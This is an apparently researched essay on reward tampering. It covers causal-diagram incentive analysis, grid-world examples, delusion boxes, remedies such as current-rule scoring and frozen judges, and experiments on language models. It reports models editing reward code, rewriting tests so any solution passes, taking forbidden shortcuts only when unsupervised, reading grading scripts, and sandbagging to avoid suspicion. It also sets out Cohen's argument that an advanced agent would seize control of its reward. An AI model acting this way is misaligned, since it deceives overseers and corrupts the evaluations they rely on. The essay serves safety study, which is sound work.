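*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The system may therefore earn more reward by changing those opinions. For example, a more emotional user may click more predictably.

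Let *U* be the total reward, *o* what the agent observes and *X* something it might influence. Influencing *X* is a means to reward if, for every optimal policy π\*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

Here *U* with the subscript *X_d* is the reward the agent would get if *X* responded to some decision *d* while everything else responded to the agent's actual decision. So the test is whether the agent's reward could change if it chose its effect on *X* separately from its other effects.

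For diagrams with one decision, the paper proves that such an incentive is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a reward. The absence of such a path therefore rules out the incentive, whatever the probabilities. Even when there is a path, the actual probabilities may not create the incentive, because an arrow means only that opinions *can* affect clicks.

In the same example, designers can remove a path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. The user's later opinions then have no effect on the reward, but the system still earns reward for choosing posts the user likes. This works only if the predictions are about the original user. A model trained on people who had already read a long series of posts would bring the effect of those posts back into the reward. The paper suggests training the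 model on posts offered one at a time.

The rule doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It also doesn't account for side effects, so a system with no incentive to change opinions may still change them. To apply the rule, the designers must know what affects what.

If something affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to get better information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates this with a fitness tracker. Changing the tracker's firmware or step count helps only by improving the agent's information, whereas changing the person's physical activity is useful in itself.

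Designers can also reduce the incentive to tamper by shortening how far ahead an agent optimises. *MONA* (2025) analyses agents trained on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval of it. Such an agent has an incentive to control only those two rewards and the state its action produces, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The agent trained this way therefore gains nothing by editing a script now to collect points later. The restriction does not protect against a false score that raises the reward immediately.

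### A reward rule that the agent can edit

Everitt and colleagues study reward tampering in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks. At each step, the agent receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. Both start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two other tiles, each of which flips one of the numbers.

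Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, with room for all three in the goal area. Once everything is in place, three plans give these rewards per step:

| Plan | Implemented reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user and bring in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and bring in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Set both numbers to +1 and bring in everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement learner that plans well picks the third plan. In the diagram, a path runs from its first action through the next reward rule to the next reward. The second plan is tampering too, even though the agent never changes the numbers, because the designers assumed that it wouldn't walk around the user to avoid a correction.

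*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the rational choice for any capable agent that tries to maximise its reward. Because such an agent counts all its future reward, it also gains by preventing people from switching it off or ending the tampering. Even the prospect of tampering later gives it a reason to protect itself and deceive people now. The argument depends on the agent trying to maximise the rewards it will actually receive, under whatever rule is in force at the time. Several remedies change that objective.

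### Scoring the future by the current rule

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent able to rewrite its own code should judge possible futures by its present reward rule. At step *k*, it replaces the first sum below with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

In the folder example, an agent that judges by the current script gains nothing by editing it, because the edit moves no files. But the agent still gives 3 points to deleting all three files, because the remedy removes a reason to edit the script without improving what the script rewards.

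The agent may follow different rules at different times, which creates a new difficulty. For example, it might bring in rocks and then have to push them out again after a correction. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of handling this.

The first version plans for the change in its reward rule. It predicts that a corrected rule would make it remove the rocks, which its present rule counts as a loss, so it avoids the user and the two tiles and gathers rocks. The intended reward is −2 per step, worse than the standard agent's −1. Because the agent chooses each action to serve the rule in force at that step, its diagram treats it as several agents. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces such multi-agent diagrams to Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, and lists reward tampering among the safety problems that researchers have modelled with successors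 to these diagrams.

The second version ignores the change and chooses each action as if its current rule would also govern all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues adapted this idea from work on agents that people can safely interrupt. In the grid world, the agent neither avoids the user nor flips the numbers, and it ends up gathering diamonds. It succeeds partly because a wall puts the user's tile on the shortest route to the rocks. The agent has no reason to avoid or seek a correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on collecting rocks.

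The results for both versions rest on assumptions about the reward rule:

1. The rule is private. It doesn't directly affect the state, so it influences the world only through the agent's actions.
2. The rule carries no information about what happens next. Given the current state and action, knowing the present and past rules doesn't change the probabilities of the next state: P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, Θ_1, …, Θ_t) = P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t).
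3. Rewards depend on states. When any rule scores step *t*, the score depends only on the state at that step, and not on which rule is then in force.

Under all three assumptions, the version that plans for change can have only one reason to influence the rule, which is to preserve it. The version that ignores change has no reason to influence the rule as long as the first and third assumptions hold.

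The assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. If other agents can read the reward rule, an agent might change it to convince them it will cooperate. The version that plans for change might alter the rule if it could learn something useful from the user's reaction. A rule that awards points for its own survival violates the third assumption.

Which version is better depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes to the rule or about an agent that resists deliberate ones.

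### Learning the intended reward

An agent can treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it, instead of following whatever rule is in force. In the grid world, an agent that knows the user is reliable goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds. If the world also contains an unreliable source of advice, the agent doesn't learn from it.

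This agent gains nothing by faking evidence about what the user wants, because faking it doesn't change what the user wants. If the user wants diamonds, an agent that persuades itself to collect rocks does worse by its own standard. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward. They assume that the feedback doesn't directly affect the state or the reward, and that the intended reward doesn't directly affect the state.

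The difficulty is deciding what the feedback means. Suppose the agent considers diamonds and rocks equally likely to be the user's goal, and the designers specify that users name their real goal 95% of the time. When the user says "diamonds", the probability that the goal is diamonds rises from 0.5 to 0.95. But if the agent pressured the user into saying it, the user may have been just as likely to say it if the goal were rocks, in which case the probability should stay at 0.5. The agent can't learn this difference from experience because it never observes the intended reward. The designers must therefore specify how to interpret every kind of feedback, including feedback the agent has distorted.

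Getting more informative feedback may also do harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences.

The approach also assumes that the intended reward is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption, using a model in which people's preferences change and the AI can influence them. The same person can then score the same event differently at different times, and the paper shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence. If the agent can make the user prefer rocks, its actions can change the intended reward, and the argument against tampering no longer holds.

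Another design uses the reward rule that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had chosen the actions. In the grid world, the safe policy goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects the numbers can predict that this policy would have led to a rule rewarding diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by flipping the numbers itself, because that doesn't change what would have happened under the safe policy.

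*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent learns nothing about the right answer from writing its own note.

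This design removes the need to specify what every kind of feedback means, but the agent must predict how the user would have behaved under the safe policy. The agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose the user learns that diamonds are fragile only after the agent breaks one, and then changes the rule. Under the safe policy, the diamond would have stayed intact and the user wouldn't have changed the rule, so the agent ignores the change.

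Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns the intended reward but ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace that process with one that simply outputs the current rule.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong and colleagues give a general test of whether an agent can manipulate what it learns about its reward. In their example, a child choosing a career accepts the answer of the first parent they ask as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's.

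A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment μ, and the history *h* of actions and observations serves only as evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

It is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over possible histories, is the same for every policy π:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

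Which of these holds depends on what the child expects the parents to say. If both parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If their answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the average is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child can still influence the result, because the choice of parent decides the career when the parents disagree. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can rig the process by picking a parent.

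Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still permit bad manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

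Rigging can lead an agent to make choices that are worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose both careers' reward functions subtract 1 point for asking the mother. The child who can rig the process still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points are then available, compared with 1 point after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent optimising an unriggable process never makes such a choice.

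They also trained agents on a small grid, where an agent lost 0.1 points for every step. The mother stood further away than the father. One agent used the ordinary learning process, and the other used the answer that a safe policy of going to the mother would have produced. The table shows the rewards of the agents' best policies, judged by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Its reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
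|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it already knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent avoids asking because, without an answer, its rule gives equal weight to the two careers. By that rule, the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent already knows what answer it would get, but its rule changes only if it actually gets one.

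The counterfactual agent does better partly by definition, because the researchers counted the mother's answer as correct and the safe policy was to ask her. Someone who trusted the father would think the ordinary agent behaved correctly in the third row. But avoiding the question when both parents would say "doctor" is a failure whichever parent one trusts.

Everitt and colleagues describe one design in which the agent learns the intended reward and another in which it uses the rule a safe policy would have led to. Both are uninfluenceable in this sense, but an uninfluenceable process can still give the agent a reason to speed up its learning in unwelcome ways.

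Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The warning applies to the agent that follows its current rule and ignores future changes, because its actions can affect which corrections it receives. This agent could therefore rig the process, but its objective gives it no reason to.

### The delusion box

An agent can also corrupt the information that its reward rule receives, without changing the rule itself. Everitt and colleagues write the observation as O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t), where Θ^O_t describes how the observation relates to the parts of the state that matter for the task. Some changes in this relationship are acceptable, such as those caused by a robot turning its head. Input tampering changes the relationship beyond the range the designers intended, for example when the robot tapes a picture over its camera.

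In the paper's second grid world, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds it last saw in the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake stays in view wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Its action affects the reward by changing the observation process, which changes the observation.

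Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied an extreme case in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that the agent can program to replace any observation with another before receiving it. They asked which of four ideal agents would use it:

- The reinforcement learner programs the box to report the maximum reward.
- An agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations programs the box to show that it has reached the goal.
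- An agent that seeks correct predictions makes its observations easy to predict.
- An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't keep using the box, because observations it generates itself teach it little about the world.

For the reinforcement learner, let *p* be the probability that the box exists and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the box is worth at least *p*. Not trying it is worth at most *p r̄* + (1 − *p*), since the agent might get full reward if there is no box. It therefore starts using the box no later than when

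$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, a probability of 0.83 is enough, and if it earns 0.2, 0.56 is enough. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and their result about knowledge-seeking covers an agent that already knows its environment.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent either stays as it is or becomes a passive program that receives no reward. The reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about threats. This supports, but only in a narrow case, the argument that tampering gives an agent a reason to protect itself.

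*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) simulated an approximation of AIXI in a maze where one tile let the agent replace all its rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶. Because the agent could plan only six steps ahead, it searched for the ordinary reward until the special tile came within six steps, then went straight there. Afterwards every action gave the same reward, so the agent did nothing useful.

Faking observations usually has a drawback for an agent, because it may need accurate ones to choose its actions. Everitt and colleagues note that this gives the agent some reason to keep its observations accurate if the reward function uses the same ones. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fake that camera's input and still get accurate observations itself.

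### Rewards based on histories and beliefs

A reward rule that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input can detect some tampering. If the tidying model rewrites the folder's index, the command that did so is in the history, even though the new index looks correct.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a history-based rule can avoid the problem whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The rule rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In their grid world, the agent would get reward for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. The proof doesn't help designers find a useful rule, because if they already knew the policy, they could just program it. The rule also doesn't stop the agent from replacing it, since it no longer determines the reward once a new rule is in force.

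In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing reward from what the agent believes about the world. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then uses it to infer the state of the world and scores that state. The model can represent the fact that an observation came from a delusion box, just as a person watching a film understands that the events on screen aren't happening in the room.

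In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent could use a "delusion box" to replace its observations, but he proves that it won't. The example has three variables, each on or off, that follow a fixed sequence except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a point whenever it correctly guesses the third, which always equals what one of the visible variables was a step earlier. An agent that keeps watching is therefore always right. If it replaces both observations, it has to extrapolate from the last real ones. Under the example's rules, its guesses are then right 96% of the time after seven steps and 72% after seventy.

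The proof depends on the world being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model doesn't need to observe the world, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard gives examples rather than a theorem about a broad class of agents. The designers must also specify what they care about before the agent has learned its model, in a form the agent can later match to that model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the model must be accurate but notes that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters. For example, an agent may shoot itself if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

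Everitt and colleagues add that the reward rule must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly even as the predictive model changes. One model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward rule would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may have reason to preserve its predictive model, which could mean resisting an improvement. An agent that ignores these changes has no reason to influence the model, provided the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

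Even then, the beliefs must contain the right information. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to keep track of a diamond only if some future observation might reveal where the diamond is. This condition holds in the grid world because the agent can clear the fakes from its view by trying to add a fifth.

### One set of weights in every role

Everitt and colleagues don't analyse a system in which the same weights are the policy, the predictor and the reward function, so applying their assumptions to one is an inference from their paper. Suppose the tidying model chooses commands, predicts their results and grades its work, and that training on its own rollouts keeps changing its weights.

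The formal model assumes privacy, meaning that a new reward rule affects the world only through actions chosen to serve that rule. This assumption probably fails here because the same weights produce both the grades and the commands. An update that makes the model more lenient about missing files may also make it more likely to delete files, whether or not deleting them serves the new rule. Even an agent that judges by its current rule and ignores future changes to it could then have a reason to alter its weights, since different weights might bring about states that the current rule scores more highly. The motive could be harmless, such as wanting to get better at tidying, but the change would also affect how the model grades. Privacy also fails if the grade appears in the transcript that the model reads before its next command.

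The assumption that the reward rule carries no information about what happens next fails as soon as the predictor learns from real results, because the predictor's weights are also the reward rule and now contain information about how the machine behaves. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude any arrow from the environment's dynamics to the rule, but training the predictor creates one. This undermines the result for the agent that plans for changes to its rule. That agent might have a reason to let its weights change, because the new ones would give it more information about the machine. The agent that ignores such changes doesn't need this assumption.

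Some kinds of self-grading can give rewards that depend only on states, such as when a fixed copy of the judge scores a list of files. Self-certainty computed from the current weights doesn't, because a weight update that makes the model more confident in the same text also raises that text's reward.

The other remedies run into similar trouble:

- To learn the intended reward from feedback, the agent needs a fixed account of what the feedback means. If the shared weights interpret it, training can change the interpretation. A complaint about a lost invoice might come to count as weak evidence of a mistake, or as none.
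- To use the rule that a safe policy would have led to, designers could train a second copy of the model on data from a safe policy and use that copy only for grading. This may be practical, but the judge and the actor would no longer share weights.
- Rewards based on beliefs require a fixed reward function, but every update to the predictor also changes the judge. The two changes might happen to match, so that the judge still reads the new beliefs correctly, but training for accurate prediction doesn't ensure this.
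- A rule based on the full history can see the command that rewrote an index. With shared weights, the rule changes along with the policy and may learn to excuse the command.

Using a frozen copy of the weights as the judge, stored where the agent can't change it, solves much of this problem. The judge then stays the same when the policy changes, so nothing the agent does to its own weights directly affects its grades. But a frozen judge can still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against one, and the policy exploited the judge's errors without changing the judge. A design that only removes the incentive to tamper wouldn't have prevented that.

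Sharing text between roles has different effects from sharing weights. If the actor and the judge read the same transcript, the actor loses information by corrupting it, so the actor has some reason to keep the transcript accurate. Giving the judge a separate summary removes that reason, unless the summary comes from a source the actor can't change.

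## Tampering and reward-seeking in trained language models

A causal diagram can show that an agent which maximises reward would gain by tampering, but it cannot show that training produces such an agent. Researchers have disagreed about whether it does since at least 2022. Experiments on language models now provide relevant evidence, though few test the question directly.

### Why an advanced agent might intervene

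Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from rewards can never tell whether the goal is the reward itself or the state of the world that the reward reports. If people send a large reward whenever the world is in a good state, the agent may conclude that its goal is to have the reward sent, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

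Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The example is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is whatever number the camera sees. The argument then needs six assumptions:

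1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it pays for information that is worth the price.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap. For example, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
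5. The agent's possible actions include some way to gain lasting control over its reward, and an advanced agent would probably find it.
6. An advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test and finds that its reward follows the camera. If the last two also hold, it secures the camera against everyone who might interfere, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world.

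Whether the test is worthwhile depends heavily on the agent's time horizon and starting beliefs. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step, control of the camera yields 1, and the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10%, testing increases expected reward when 0.1 × 0.2 × *N* exceeds 0.8, where *N* is the number of steps remaining. That requires more than 40 steps, so an agent that cares only about its next five rewards wouldn't run the test. At a probability of one in a billion, the test requires more than four billion steps. Cohen thinks a chess program is in roughly that position, because "winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess.

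Cohen doubts that an agent would gain much from lesser tampering, because people would notice and switch it off. So a model that clumsily edits a test file isn't behaving like the agent in this argument. A model may also leave its reward alone only because it can't secure it.

### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the step from "trained with reward" to "tries to get reward". The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. After an action *a* in state *s*, these methods change the policy's weights θ in proportion to

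$$\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Reward enters the formula only through the advantage *Â*, which sets how much more or less likely the action becomes. The formula doesn't require the policy to represent reward. When an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network is probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens that processing. If the agent later learns that a button triggers the reward, pressing it would train the agent to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. An agent that cares about rubbish therefore has a reason not to press it.

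Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, yet people don't mainly pursue it. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require a learner to explore far more than any real agent does.

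Turner's claim is only about an agent's primary goal, so it is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Turner expects capable agents to care about reward to some lesser degree. If an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, training will reinforce those thoughts. A broad curriculum could also lead an agent to care about reward, since reward is one thing that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. The essay does not analyse pretrained language models, which may be the hardest case for the claim because they are trained on text about reward before they receive any.

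In the interview, Cohen replies that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games must work out what counts as success in each one. It has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that anything could maximise reward far better than people do unless it was trying to.

The first reply seems right about agents that must discover their task. But an agent can use a score as evidence about the task without valuing the score itself, just as a student can learn from marks without wanting to forge them. Cohen's argument still needs the third assumption to show that an agent that learns from its score will also value it.

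### An observation that would separate the two views

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The tidying model, for example, might have to choose between a command that leaves the files where they are but makes the script record full marks, and one that files everything correctly but makes the script record zero. If a model reliably chose the marks across many kinds of task, that would be strong evidence against Turner's view.

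Ordinary reward hacking doesn't by itself show whether a model planned around its evaluation. The tidying model might delete its three files because deletion earned points in training, or because it worked out what the script counts and acted on that. It helps to know how the opportunity arose. Researchers may have put the evaluator within the model's reach, the model may have found an exploit by trial and error during training, or it may have reasoned about its grader before trying anything. The last case is closest to what Cohen describes.

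### Models with access to their evaluators

In an early experiment of this kind, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never been trained to edit. It edited the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The experiment showed that milder gaming can generalise to reward-function tampering, but that the tendency was weak in a 2024 model, even though its training had encouraged gaming and it could edit the code.

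Tampering attempts are far more common in recent work on agents that train machine-learning models. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) gave agents built on two language models a workspace in which they could change how the test score was computed or reported. They tried to do so in about half of the episodes. Locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts but increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. It did not stop scripted attacks that used the held-out test data, which required a second defence. Agents may also have innocent reasons to edit evaluation code, so the frequency of attempts is stronger evidence of the need for locks than of the agents' motives.

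Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, followed such behaviour through training. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems with GRPO. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the test function, though no prompt suggested it. With medium and hard problems, both models went through the same three phases, in each of five runs:

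1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but the model's own solutions usually failed the new tests too.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that accepted any solution, and this soon dominated.

Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but some of the early rewrites may have come from an ordinary coding habit and overwritten the evaluator by accident. Programmers often write tests for their own code, and the early rewrites contained real checks. Training could then have turned a harmless habit into an exploit without the model planning one.

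Whether and when the models returned to rewriting depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. Suppose all of a model's programs compile and it solves 10% of the problems. Honest work then averages 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 points, while rewriting averages 2 if half of the rewrites succeed. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to rewriting, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. Lowering the limit on how many correct solutions could count towards each update, from 50 down to 10, made both models switch to rewriting sooner.

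They then looked for traces of hacking inside the models. From pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, they computed a direction in the models' internal activity for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and being aware of evaluation. The shortcut direction tracked hacking most closely. A randomly chosen hacking attempt scored higher on it than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time, while directions for features such as formality did little better than chance. The other two concepts showed weaker and less consistent patterns. This suggests these models rewrote the tests because it was easy, rather than as part of a strategy aimed at the evaluator. But the evidence is correlational, and models with 3 or 4 billion parameters may be too weak for such a strategy.

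### What training finds by trial and error

In GRPO, reward can reinforce an action only if the action appears in a rollout. If a model finds an exploit once in 10,000 rollouts, about one in every 1,250 groups of eight rollouts will contain it. But if the exploit is the only success in its group, it receives a large advantage, and training makes it more common. What a model happens to try early can therefore matter as much as which actions would get the highest reward.

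*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests agents on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. Several of the games record both an implemented reward and an intended reward that the agent can't see. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent loses points for taking it only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, which is input tampering. In Boat Race, arrow tiles give points for moving the right way round a track, and an agent can collect them by stepping back and forth.

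They first tested four larger models without any training on the games. The table shows averages for two of them.

| Game | Model | Implemented reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
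| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao read these results as reward hacking that emerges without training. The scores fit that description only loosely, because the models were also poor at getting the implemented reward. In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 out of a maximum of roughly 55. In Boat Race, it stepped back and forth between two tiles and earned less than the model that completed laps. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the shortcut even when the supervisor was there, which a model seeking reward would not do.

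The prompts also didn't mention the goal or how the games awarded points. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its intended reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They point out that this is still well short of 48.4, but the instruction closed more than half of the gap, so misunderstanding probably explains much of the untrained behaviour. Misunderstanding can also produce good scores. In a game that tests whether agents accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect.

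The reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters initially scored near the bottom in four of the games and showed no comparable gap between the implemented and intended rewards until they were trained with GRPO. In Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth, reaching an implemented reward of about 22 and an intended reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned an implemented reward of only 24 by completing laps, so that reward would have favored laps only slightly, even if the smaller models had tried them.

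In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 on the implemented reward, close to the maximum, and about 25 on the intended one. It seems to have learned to take the shortcut across the forbidden tile only when the supervisor was absent, since a model that always took it would lose points under supervision and couldn't score so high on the implemented reward. Training can produce this behavior without any general interest in reward, because the text of the game shows whether the supervisor is there.

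The researchers tried to make the models explore more. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor without preventing it. Comparing individual steps instead of whole rollouts didn't help, and neither did a longer history. A small bonus for unpredictable output made almost no difference, and a larger one made the text incoherent.

Most of the trained models did badly at another game, Island Navigation, even though it has no gap between the rewards. They treated water as the goal and walked into it, which ended the game and so lost them fewer points than wandering about. One run of the largest model found the real goal and scored about 45. The others settled on the best behavior they had tried, as Turner's account would predict, and missed most of the available reward.

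### How hacking spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025), found that models which learned to hack their coding tasks also became more misaligned in settings unlike those tasks. One partial remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. The model still hacks and receives the reward, but the wider misalignment is weaker. This fits Turner's account well, because the effect of the same reward depends on how the model interpreted its actions when it earned it.

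The effect also varies between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some exploits and testing them on others. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models hacked the new problems much more often afterwards, whether or not the prompt asked for it. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. Results from one family may therefore be weak evidence about another. The gridworld models that Çağatan and Zhao trained with reinforcement learning were all Qwen.

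Agents that rewrite their own harness can pass on an exploit without any change to their weights. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such agents keep their modified code between rounds, so tampering can accumulate. If the tidying model loosens its checking script in one round, every later version inherits the looser script and uses it to check further changes.

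### Models that reason about their graders

Some models think about how they will be graded without any prompting. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect several reports on frontier models:

- Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
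- A Claude Mythos model obtained correct answers without authorisation and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. The evaluator METR recorded its highest detected cheating rate for any public model on the same test set-up.
- In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

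Some versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training also frequently searched for the grading script and read it. The Fable 5 result is the most informative of these because it shows that the representation of the grader affected the model's behavior. The Mythos case shows planning around possible checks, but a model can aim to avoid detection without aiming for reward.

Højmark and colleagues tested the effect of such beliefs directly. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers rather than stating the grader's preference in a prompt, because models may recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised the test and sided with the user. One copy of a model learned from the documents that the grader prefers double quotation marks in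 code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, the first will use double quotation marks and the second will use single ones.

The documents had to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, where the documents described only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would agree, and adopted it. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. It failed mainly on the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

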